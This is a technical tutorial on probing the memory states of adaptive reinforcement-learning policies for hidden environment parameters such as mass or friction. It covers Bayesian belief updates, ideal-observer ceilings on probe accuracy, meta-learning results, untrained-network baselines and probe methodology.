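# Probing the memory states of adaptive policies for beliefs about environment parameters

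## What an adaptive policy remembers, and what it means to look for a belief in it

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that turns what a robot or simulated agent has observed into its next action. Engineers usually train it by trial and error in simulation and then freeze its weights. Some frozen policies, called adaptive policies, still change their behaviour within an episode (one run of the task) because they carry forward a memory of earlier observations. This memory may hold information about the surroundings that no sensor measures, such as the mass of an object or the friction of a floor. Researchers look for this information by training small decoders, called probes, on the memory.

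*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand to a requested orientation. The policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the remaining rotation. It did not receive the block's size, which the simulator rescaled by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05 for each episode. The reward depended only on progress in the rotation, goals reached and drops. Even so, after five seconds of simulated handling, the network's memory was enough to predict correctly whether the block was bigger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

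A natural description of this is that the policy believes the block is large. That description can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

### A parameter hidden for the whole episode

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) formalized this setting in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states s, actions a, a reward, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. They add a parameter θ to the rule, which becomes T(s′ | s, a, θ). The environment draws θ from a distribution P(θ) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent does not observe θ. For the robot hand, θ would include the size and mass of the block and the friction of its surfaces.

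This is easier than handling hidden information in general for two reasons. If θ were known, the problem would be an ordinary decision process, in which a good policy can depend on the current state alone. The value of θ also stays fixed during the episode, so evidence about it can only accumulate.

A policy without access to θ has to work from its history, Hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far. Suppose for simplicity that the observations reveal the state exactly. A Bayesian reasoner would start from b₁(θ) = P(θ) and update after every step:

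bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ bₜ(θ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)

Each candidate value of θ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what just happened. These weights form the distribution bₜ, which is a belief in the strict sense. When the sensors are noisy, the update has to track the state as well as θ, which takes much more computation.

Few trained policies are designed to perform such a calculation. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) avoided it because an explicit belief requires a model of the dynamics and updating it takes a lot of computation. They instead trained recurrent networks to summarize the history, using only reward to shape what the networks kept. Nobody specifies what such a network stores about θ, if anything, so finding out requires examining its memory.

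### Robust to every θ, or adapted to this one

Domain randomization is the usual way to train these policies. The simulator draws a new θ from a distribution P for each episode, and training maximizes the average return over these draws, E[J(π, θ)], where J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in the environment with parameter θ. Researchers hope the real robot will behave like another draw from P.

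A policy can score well on that average either by finding one behaviour that is tolerable for every θ, which makes it robust, or by working out something about the present θ and behaving accordingly, which makes it adaptive. A drawback of robustness is that a policy that must suit very different dynamics may favour cautious actions even on the nominal robot, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). In some problems, no single behaviour is tolerable for every θ.

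Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a one-line example. Let xₜ be a deviation from some target and uₜ the control, with

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Without control, the deviation grows by a tenth at every step, staying on one side of the target if a = 1.1 and switching sides each step if a = −1.1. A memoryless linear controller uₜ = k·xₜ changes the rule to xₜ₊₁ = (a + k)·xₜ, so the deviation shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1. These ranges do not overlap, so no single k works for both values of a.

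A controller with one step of memory, uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁, stabilizes both systems. Once the motion settles, xₜ is about 0.85 times xₜ₋₁ in one system and about −0.85 times xₜ₋₁ in the other, so the controller is equivalent to a gain of roughly −0.25 on the present deviation in the first and +0.25 in the second. The gain has the correct sign in each system, even though no part of the controller is an estimate of a.

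That trick doesn't work if the unknown sign is on the control instead, as in xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + b·uₜ plus noise with b = ±1.1. Fujinami and colleagues report that no linear controller works for this system, with or without memory. An obvious nonlinear remedy is to apply a control input, see which way the system moves, and choose the sign of later inputs accordingly. This is much closer to what people mean by identifying a system.

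General theory supports the same conclusion. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat a randomized simulator as a set of M possible environments, one of which is the real one, and compare the best policy under randomization with the best policy for the real environment. Over N steps the shortfall is at most of order D·√(M³N·log(MN)), where D bounds the expected travel time between any two states, so the shortfall per step shrinks toward zero as the episode lengthens. Without memory, the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to N. These results concern an ideal optimal policy and are little guide to what a particular network will learn.

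Memory also does not help with every θ. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart and noted that the best policy stayed the same: if the pole falls left, move left. A policy for that task therefore gains nothing by working out the pole's length.

Heess and colleagues used a harder version in which the agent must first swing the pole up. They varied the pole's length between episodes and withheld all velocities. An agent with recurrent memory solved the task every time, and a memoryless one failed entirely. Part of that failure came from the missing velocities, since a memoryless agent that received them partly solved the task, though less reliably than the recurrent agent. Only this smaller difference between the two agents is relevant to the hidden length.

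Two years later, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to a physical robot. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, they trained an arm to push a puck to a target while randomizing 95 parameters, including the mass of the puck (0.1 to 0.4 kg) and the damping of the joints (0.2 to 20 times the default). An earlier approach had trained a separate module to predict chosen parameters and passed its estimates to the policy. Peng and colleagues objected that someone must then decide in advance which parameters matter. They instead gave the policy a recurrent memory and left it to infer the dynamics itself, which is now called implicit system identification. The recurrent branch of the network received the state and the previous action but not the goal, so that it would focus on inferring the dynamics. A second network, which scored the policy's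 actions during training, received the true parameters. The parameters therefore influenced the learning signal, but no training objective required the policy to predict them.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory, randomized training | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| No recurrence, last 8 states and actions as input, randomized training | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
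| Memoryless, randomized training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Memoryless, no randomization | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Most of the improvement on the real arm came from randomization without memory, which raised the success rate from 0 to 0.67 by making the policy robust. Adding memory raised the rate to 0.89, but with so few trials the extra 0.22 is only about one and a half times its standard error. Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which changed its friction, and the recurrent policy still succeeded in 0.91 of attempts. This could mean that the memory encoded the new friction, but it could equally mean that the pushing strategy works across a wide range of friction. Success rates cannot distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to examine the memory itself.

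### Where the memory sits

The memory state is whatever the policy carries from one step to the next. In the robot hand and the pushing arm it belongs to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that keeps two vectors, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each step the network computes a candidate update gₜ and three gates fₜ, iₜ and qₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous hidden state. Then

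cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = qₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate f sets how much of the old cell state survives, i how much new material enters, and q how much of the result shows in the hidden state. With an entry of f near 1 and the matching entry of i near 0, a number can sit in c almost unchanged for a long time, which suits a quantity that stays constant for the episode. Later layers receive only h. A fact about the block can therefore be present in c while q keeps it out of h, in which case it has no effect on the current action but may affect a later one. A study that probes h and a study that probes c are asking slightly different things.

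A transformer instead keeps its past inputs, or vectors computed from them, in a context window. At position t, each attention layer computes a weighted average Σⱼ αₜⱼ·vⱼ of vectors vⱼ from positions up to t, where the weights αₜⱼ depend on the relevance score the layer gives each position. The transformer's memory state is the set of activations over that context.

An LSTM must compress its history into two fixed-size vectors, so it has to discard information. A transformer can still access every observation in its window, so a powerful enough decoder applied to the whole context could infer θ even if the policy never did. Probing the activation at the latest position is more informative, because the network produces its action from that activation.

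### Reading the memory, and three meanings of "belief"

To build a probe, researchers freeze the policy, run it in many simulated environments, and record its memory state along with the true θ, which is known from the simulator. They then train a small model, often a linear one, to predict θ from the memory state, and test it on environments not used to fit it. If the probe predicts θ better than stated baselines, θ is decodable from the memory state.

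The 80% figure for block size was among the first such results for a robot policy. The follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), extended the method to four physical parameters, read from both the hidden and cell states.

On the weakest reading, saying that the policy has a belief about the block's size means only that its memory state carries information about size, so that someone who saw the state could guess the size better than someone who did not. A probe measures this directly. The claim is modest because it can hold even if the network has never computed size as such. Fingertips sit further apart around a larger block, so a probe could recover something about size from a memory that held only recent fingertip positions.

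On a stricter reading, the memory represents a belief only if it encodes the distribution bₜ(θ), or something equivalent to it. It would then have to encode how uncertain the size still is as well as the best guess. The best guess might be the same after one brief touch as after five seconds of handling, but a state that represents a belief in this sense would differ between the two cases. Probe accuracy on a big-or-small question cannot show whether the memory encodes this uncertainty, because a single running estimate that is sometimes wrong could produce the same 80%.

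*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) states the strict version, in which an agent that does not observe θ must maintain a belief over its values. This is a reasonable way to design an agent, but it is too strong as a claim about every policy that copes with a hidden parameter. The controller uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁ copes with one without maintaining a distribution over anything.

On the remaining reading, the policy acts on the information. It grips the block as it does because its memory state indicates a large one, and if an experimenter replaced that state with one typical of a small block, the policy would change its grip accordingly. A policy may not use the information even when a probe decodes it very accurately. For example, any decoder might be able to recover the pole's length from a pole-balancing policy's memory, even though none of the policy's actions depend on that information.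 Researchers in this field use "belief" in all of these senses, most often the weakest, so a reader has to check which one the experiment supports.

The first step in studying such a memory is to test whether a probe can predict the parameter from it better than the current observation alone would allow. The next is to check whether training put that information there. A recurrent network with random weights also carries traces of its inputs, which a probe can often exploit, so the same probe needs to be run on an untrained network given the same history. Only then is it worth testing whether the policy uses the information. That requires intervening on the memory state, because successful decoding doesn't show whether the information affects the policy's actions.

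Even if a policy uses a parameter encoded in its memory, the parameter may not belong to a model of the world. The policy might have learned only a direct link from "large block" to "wider grip", whereas a model would support predictions about the results of actions, including actions the policy does not take. A policy with such a model may or may not use it to plan. Planning means evaluating possible futures before acting, and a network could have everything needed for that and still choose each action without comparing any futures.

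## Working out what the memory should contain before probing it

A probe score is hard to interpret without an expected score to compare it with. Suppose a probe predicts floor friction from a walking robot's memory with an R² of 0.6, so its predictions account for 60% of the variance in friction across environments. The network may have discarded the information needed to predict the rest, or the robot's observations may never have contained it. Researchers can often distinguish these cases by calculating how much the robot's history reveals about friction. Calculating how much return a policy gains by using friction also helps predict whether training will preserve that information.

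### How much a history reveals

Over a whole history, the Bayesian update multiplies the prior by one factor for each transition:

bₜ(θ) ∝ P(θ) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁, θ) · … · T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θ)

The policy chose its actions without access to θ, so the probabilities of those choices are the same for every candidate θ and cancel out of the posterior over θ. The actions still matter because they determine which transitions occur.

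A transition changes the relative weight of two candidates only if they gave it different probabilities. A robot hand that hasn't touched a block has no evidence about the block's mass. Sometimes no amount of evidence can separate two parameters. If a motor's unknown strength F and an object's unknown mass m affect the motion only through F/m, the history can determine the ratio, but many pairs of F and m will fit it equally well. The ratio is then a better target for a probe than either parameter alone.

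When the sensors are noisy, the belief has to cover the state and θ together. If O(o′ | s′) is the probability of observing o′ in state s′, the update becomes

bₜ₊₁(s′, θ) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a, θ) · bₜ(s, θ)

A memory can support these updates without keeping the whole history. A summary φ(Hₜ) is a sufficient statistic for θ if P(θ | Hₜ) = P(θ | φ(Hₜ)), so that nothing else in the history would improve the inference. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient. With a flat prior, the probability that the next toss is heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is 3/5 after either heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal because it differs between histories that lead to the same belief.

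*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) states that the currently observed state and the posterior over whatever is hidden are together sufficient for control. A policy that receives both can discard the rest of the history without losing return.

### The ceiling set by an ideal observer

An ideal observer is a Bayesian calculation applied to the same history that the policy received. Suppose θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each informative step provides a measurement y = θ + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 4. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, adds up across independent measurements. The prior contributes 1 and each measurement contributes 1/4, so after n measurements

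posterior variance = 1/(1 + n/4)

posterior mean = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 4)

The running total and the count n are therefore a sufficient statistic. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate computed from the history, and its expected squared error equals the posterior variance. Since the memory state is computed from the history, no probe can do better. With a prior variance of 1, the highest possible R² is 1 minus the posterior variance, or n/(n + 4).

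| Measurements | Posterior variance | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

After 12 measurements, an R² of 0.70 would mean the probe had recovered nearly everything available. After 100 measurements, the ceiling is 0.96, so the same score would mean a good deal was missing. A score of 0.85 after 12 measurements, if too high to be due to chance, would suggest an error, such as θ leaking into one of the policy's inputs.

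Only informative steps count towards n. If a robot's foot touches the floor in 4 of 12 steps, and friction can only be inferred from contact, then n is 4 and the ceiling is 0.50. The calculation must also use the histories this policy generated, since a policy that explored more would have collected more evidence.

Most simulators are too complicated for an exact formula for the posterior. A particle filter approximates it by tracking many candidate values of θ and reweighting each by how well it predicts the observations. Another option is to train a large network to predict the true θ from complete histories. Its accuracy on new environments estimates a lower bound on how accurately θ can be inferred from the history, because a better network might extract more.

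### Why training on many environments favours Bayesian behaviour

The ceiling only limits what a memory can contain. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect that training will put something there. It analyses memory-based meta-learning, in which a network with memory trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution and adapts to each through its memory alone. Training an adaptive policy with domain randomization is one example.

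The argument is easiest to follow for prediction. In each episode, the training program draws θ from P(θ) and generates observations xₜ from it, without ever giving θ to the network. It penalizes the network by −log π(xₜ), where π(xₜ) is the probability the network assigned to xₜ before observing it.

Consider all the training episodes that begin with the same history h. The network starts each of them from the same memory state and receives the same inputs, so it must give the same prediction in all of them. The values of θ behind these episodes differ, and by Bayes' rule their frequencies follow the posterior P(θ | h). The prediction with the lowest average penalty is therefore the average over that posterior:

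P(xₜ | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(xₜ | θ, h)

A network that minimizes the penalty makes the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Earlier observations can affect its later predictions only through the memory state, so that state must contain a sufficient statistic for those predictions.

The same reasoning applies to reward. For episodes that share a history, the best action is the one with the highest expected return under the posterior, including the benefit of any information it reveals. A policy that always takes this action is Bayes-optimal. It is harder to learn than a predictor because the histories depend on the policy's own actions, which change during training.

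Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells to predict coin tosses in sequences of ten. When they plotted its memory states along the two main directions of variation, the states formed a lattice resembling the diagram of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

The argument assumes that training reaches the minimum, that the network can represent the solution, and that its memory is large enough. It also applies only to values of θ that the training distribution covers. If a simulator never draws friction below 0.4, the ideal posterior assigns zero probability to friction below 0.4, whatever the evidence. Nothing in the objective favours a minimal memory, so a trained network may represent heads-tails and tails-heads differently even though both give the same posterior.

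### What a policy gains by knowing θ

With reward as the only training signal, a policy has a reason to store θ only if θ affects which action is best. The value of knowing θ measures this as the return lost when behaviour cannot depend on θ:

V = E_θ[max_π J(π, θ)] − max_π E_θ[J(π, θ)]

The left-hand term allows a different policy for each θ. The right-hand term requires one policy for all of them, with no way of inferring θ from the history. Suppose a walking robot is equally likely to face a high-grip or a slippery floor and can take long or short strides, with these returns:

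| Behaviour | High-grip floor | Slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long strides | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always short strides | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Strides chosen to suit the floor | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The best fixed behaviour scores 6 and the informed one scores 8, so knowing the floor adds 2. Memory can add at most this much, because a real policy has to spend part of the episode identifying the floor.

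Now suppose that a heavy payload lowers every return in the table by 1. The best stride on each floor is unchanged, so knowing the payload doesn't help the policy choose a stride, even though the payload affects the return and may be easy to infer. The pole's length in Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's pole-balancing example is a parameter of this kind.

A policy may need only a coarse representation of a parameter worth knowing. Suppose friction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and long strides are best whenever it exceeds 0.5. The policy then needs only one bit to choose its stride, recording which side of that threshold friction is on. A probe with access to only that bit would predict 0.25 or 0.75, leaving a residual variance of 1/48, compared with 1/12 for friction itself. Its R² would be 0.75, so a memory with no graded estimate of friction can still produce a fairly high R². Scoring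 the probe separately within each half of the range would reveal this, because a one-bit memory gives an R² of zero within each half.

One bit is enough to choose the stride but may not be enough to update that choice. If the measurements are noisy, a memory that contains only the current conclusion doesn't indicate how much contrary evidence should overturn it. In the Gaussian example, the policy would still need the running total, though not the count, even if its action depended only on whether θ was more likely to be positive or negative. The memory is therefore most likely to contain graded information while evidence is still arriving, and the policy no longer needs that information afterwards.

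Many training methods also fit a value function, which estimates future return. A heavy payload lowers the return by 1, so an accurate estimate has to reflect the payload even though the best action doesn't depend on it. When the policy and the value function share a memory, a probe may decode the payload from it just because the value function uses it.

### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

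*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have exact solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next observation from a Bernoulli, categorical, exponential or Gaussian distribution with a hidden parameter. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers whose average payouts it must learn. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new θ drawn from a known prior.

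The learners were LSTMs with fully connected layers before and after the memory. Each layer had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits, so the hidden and cell states together contained 64 or 512 numbers. The exact Bayesian agents needed only two to four numbers, such as the counts of successes and failures for each lever. After training, the two kinds of agent behaved almost identically, and ten separately initialized networks per task converged on the same behaviour.

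Two systems can behave alike while computing differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memories. They treated each agent as a state machine, which has a rule for moving from one memory state to the next and a rule for producing outputs. Machine M simulates machine N if a function φ translates every state of N into a state of M under two conditions:

- Translating N's states along any sequence of inputs gives the states that M itself would pass through on those inputs.
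- For every state s of N and every input, M in state φ(s) produces the same output as N in state s.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

For trained networks this can hold only approximately. Mikulik and colleagues reduced the LSTM's memory to its principal components (its main directions of variation), keeping as many as there were numbers in the Bayesian agent's state, and trained a small network to serve as φ. They measured state dissimilarity on 500 new episodes as the mean squared error between the translated and real states. They also measured output dissimilarity, the difference in predictions or rewards when the receiving machine runs from the translated state.

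Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent gave low dissimilarity in both states and outputs, so the Bayesian agent simulated the LSTM closely. In the other direction, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTM's memory was sufficient but not minimal. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may be in a different state after each, and no function can map one state to two. Their procedure also set the LSTM's remaining components to average values, which might have disturbed some outputs.

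The tasks were small, and the networks could represent the optimal solutions. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks, networks are not guaranteed to be able to represent the optimal solution or to converge to it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a similar result for a different architecture, finding that transformers can match exact posteriors on tasks where the answer can be checked.

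### Why an untrained network can look Bayesian

In the bandit tasks, LSTMs with random weights often had state dissimilarity no higher than that of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to produce a distinct trajectory of memory states for each input history, so the memory retains the inputs in scrambled form. A flexible decoder can then compute the sufficient statistic itself from those inputs.

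A decoder can recover the number of heads in a series of coin tosses even if the memory's update rule doesn't count them. Let the memory be a single number, mₜ = 0.5·mₜ₋₁ + xₜ, starting from zero, with x = 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After heads-tails-heads the memory is 1.25, after tails-heads-heads it is 1.5, and after heads-heads-tails it is 0.75. Every sequence of a given length produces a different number, whose binary digits are the tosses in reverse order, so a decoder could recover the number of heads by counting the 1s. If the memory has many units that forget at different rates, even a linear decoder can do well, because a weighted sum of the units can give old and recent tosses nearly equal weight.

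Low state dissimilarity from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent is essentially a successful probe, so the same doubt applies to any probe without an untrained-network baseline. A low-dimensional memory also does not show that the network has learned, because the principal components that Mikulik and colleagues kept explained 93% to 98% of the variance before training and 88% to 97% afterwards.

### How training changes the information in memory

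Another approach is to track the memory throughout training, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) did in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the return of each action. At intervals, they estimated the mutual information (the average number of bits that one variable provides about another) between the hidden state and the correct Bayesian belief.

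In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 102 non-terminal states, so the belief can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The estimated information rose during training to about 6.5 bits in the best networks, and no network below 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Information and return correlated at 0.82 across networks and stages of training.

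The 102 states are 51 positions in each of two layouts, so position accounts for 5.67 bits of the total and the layout, the only parameter fixed for the episode, accounts for 1. A network could retain more than 5 bits after losing the layout, but not 6.5, because position alone supplies at most 5.67. Choosing the turn requires only the layout bit, but these networks estimated discounted returns, which grow as the agent approaches the treasure, so position was useful too.

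A second environment is closer to having hidden dynamics, because the agent cannot observe its orientation, which determines where each movement command leads. The agent starts each episode facing one of four directions and climbs a mountain guided only by noisy altitude readings. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief with a particle filter. Return rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, and the overall correlation between the two was 0.60.

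A reservoir effect alone would not explain why information increases with training. The increase might come from changes in the policy, which lead it to visit different states and generate different histories. To check this, Lambrechts and colleagues measured the information on histories from other policies, including a fully random one, and found that it still increased during training.

They also tested whether networks discard information that is irrelevant to the reward. They added randomly drifting variables that had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them, to the maze and to a simpler version of the mountain task in which the agent always starts facing north. During training, the hidden state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with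 four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still carried more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. A probe could therefore decode a parameter even while training was gradually removing it from memory.

### Where recurrent agents fall short of Bayesian inference

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to harder problems. It compared a recurrent agent trained only on reward with one whose memory was trained only to predict the next observation and reward. In both agents, the recurrent layer fed a small bottleneck layer, which the network used to produce its actions.

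The table gives the state dissimilarity when translating from the Bayesian agent to the bottleneck, multiplied by 100. Lower values mean a closer match, and values are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Trained on reward only | Memory trained on prediction | Near-optimal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | Both |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | Both |
| Moving tiger, unreliable reports | 7.1 | 2.3 | Prediction only |
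| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | Prediction only |

In the tiger task, an agent can open one of two doors, gaining 10 if it finds the treasure and losing 100 if it finds the tiger, or it can lose 1 to listen for a report of the tiger's location that is correct 70% of the time. If the tiger stayed put, two agreeing reports would raise the probability that it is behind the reported door to 0.84, and opening the other door would still lose about 7 on average. A third agreeing report would raise the probability to 0.93, and opening the other door would then gain about 2 on average. In the table's version of the task, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step, so reports become less informative as they age.

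The oracle bandit has ten ordinary levers, one of which pays 5 while the rest pay 1. An eleventh lever, the oracle, pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the best lever. Over six pulls, pulling the oracle once and then the best lever five times earns 25.55 on average, compared with 14.4 for trying the ordinary levers in turn until one pays 5. The agent trained on reward learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the information consistently. Training on reward therefore isn't guaranteed to produce a usable representation of information, even when that information is highly valuable.

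The result also depends on which part of the network is probed. In the two-armed bandit, the prediction-trained agent's recurrent layer was further from the Bayesian state than the reward-trained agent's (21.4 against 11.4), but the prediction-trained agent's bottleneck was much closer. Kuo and colleagues also found that untrained recurrent layers translated well into Bayesian states, as expected from the reservoir effect.

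The memory states may also represent uncertainty poorly. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) fitted approximate probability distributions to the representations of ordinary recurrent agents after training, and the estimates were overconfident under several modelling assumptions. The approximation itself may cause some of this overconfidence.

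## Collecting memory states, fitting a probe and choosing baselines

Once researchers have an estimate of how much the history reveals about θ, they can measure how much of it a probe recovers from the memory state. The full procedure is:

1. Freeze the policy's weights.
2. Draw a large number of simulated environments, each with its own θ.
3. Run an episode in each environment, starting from an empty memory.
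4. Record the memory state at the same few time steps in every episode, for example steps 1, 25 and 100.
5. Label every recorded state with the θ of its environment.
6. Divide the environments into a fitting set, a tuning set and a test set.
7. Fit a separate probe for each time step on the fitting set, choose its settings on the tuning set, and score it once on the test set.

Evidence about θ accumulates during an episode, so a probe's score on a mix of early and late memory states depends on how many of each the researcher included. Scoring the probe at fixed time steps avoids this and allows a comparison with an ideal observer at the same point in the episode. The score at step 1 is also a check for errors, because the policy has not acted yet and the probe should do no better than guessing unless the first observation reveals θ.

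### One episode is one draw of θ

Since θ is constant within an episode, all memory states from one episode have the same label. They show how the memory fluctuates under one value of θ, but not how it differs between values. A hundred episodes of a thousand steps each provide 100,000 memory states but only 100 examples of θ.

Splitting the data by time step can produce a high score even when the memory contains no information about θ. Suppose a walking robot's memory consists of 128 numbers, which settle in each episode into a pattern that depends only on the robot's random starting posture. With 100 episodes, a linear probe has enough weights to map each pattern to any friction value, provided no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. If states from every episode appear in both the fitting and test sets, the probe can match each test state to its episode's friction, giving an R² close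 to 1. On new environments, it would do no better than guessing.

The number of environments also determines the error bars. An accuracy of 80% on 100 test environments has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Treating 100,000 time steps as independent would give 0.13 points, which is far too small if the probe tends to be right or wrong for a whole episode. For the same reason, *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a study of classifiers that infer drones' intent, reports cluster-level p-values.

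Published descriptions sometimes leave the split unclear. Chamachot (2026), in *Evaluating Factor-Wise Auxiliary Dynamics Supervision for Latent Structure and Robustness*, fitted probes to policies for a simulated humanoid robot, using about 36,000 samples and five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation). The paper does not state whether samples from the same episode stayed in the same fifth. If they did not, the scores may be too high. The highest R² was 0.10, so lower scores would strengthen the conclusion that the probes recovered little.

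Choosing the best of many probes by their test results also inflates scores. With a probe for every combination of ten layers and four time steps, the best of the 40 will look better than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of language-model policies, prevented this with nested cross-validation, choosing the layer within the fitting data and testing only that choice on the remaining data.

### Linear, ridge and neural-network probes

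A linear probe predicts θ as a weighted sum of the numbers in the memory state m, θ̂ = w·m + b. For a two-way label such as "large" or "small", a logistic version turns the sum into a probability. Ridge regression is a linear probe with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights, which makes it less likely to fit noise when the memory has many units and there are few environments. A small neural network adds a hidden layer, so it can also combine the numbers nonlinearly.

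If a linear probe succeeds, some direction in the memory tracks θ. The policy's next layer also begins by computing weighted sums, so it could obtain θ in one step, although it may not. A neural-network probe supports a weaker claim about the policy. For example, if a memory contains the force of a recent push and the resulting acceleration, the probe could divide the force by the acceleration to get the object's mass, even if the policy never does.

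Chamachot found that the choice of probe substantially affected the results. For an LSTM policy, ridge regression predicted friction with an R² of 0.026, while a network with one hidden layer of 64 units reached 0.101. The memory may encode friction nonlinearly, or the larger probe may have computed it from other stored quantities.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* distinguishes encoding from decodability, which are easy to confuse. A representation encodes a property if the two share information, whether or not a probe can extract it. Decodability depends on the family of probes, so "linearly decodable" is more precise than "decodable".

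Researchers disagree about how large a probe should be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) aims for the tightest bound on the information present, so it uses deep networks, training 50 for each estimate and keeping the one that does best on validation data. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data and may learn the task themselves. For an adaptive policy, more data means more environments. A probe with 64 hidden units on a 128-number memory has 8,321 weights, so a thousand environments are few by comparison. A linear probe is better for testing whether the policy can easily access θ, and a larger one is better for estimating how much information about θ the memory contains.

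### Converting accuracy and R² to bits

Accuracy and R² are on different scales, but both can be converted to bits. The mutual information between θ and the memory state m is

I(θ; m) = H(θ) − H(θ | m)

where H(θ) is the uncertainty about θ in bits before seeing the memory, and H(θ | m) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Suppose a probe assigns probability q(θ | m) to each value of θ. Its cross-entropy L is the average of −log₂ q(θ | m) at the true values. If p(θ | m) is the correct posterior, then

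L = H(θ | m) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones and is never negative. L is therefore at least H(θ | m), which gives

I(θ; m) ≥ H(θ) − L

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give the same bound in terms of compression. A better probe can raise the estimate, but the estimate can exceed the true information only through sampling error. The cross-entropy L must be measured on new environments, because an overfitted probe can have a very low cross-entropy on the data it was fitted to.

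Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on a balanced two-way label, so H = 1 bit. Giving probability 0.8 to whichever answer the probe chooses and 0.2 to the other makes the cross-entropy

L = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72

The memory therefore contains at least 0.28 bits about the label. For example, if the memory determined the label in 60% of environments and provided no information in the rest, a probe would still be 80% accurate (0.6 + 0.4/2), but the memory would contain 0.6 bits. Scoring the probe's probabilities instead of only its answers can distinguish these cases.

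For a Gaussian θ with variance σ², a probe with a given R² has a mean squared error of (1 − R²)σ². A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean square, so the uncertainty left in θ is at most that of a Gaussian with variance (1 − R²)σ². Subtracting the entropies gives

I(θ; m) ≥ −½ log₂(1 − R²)

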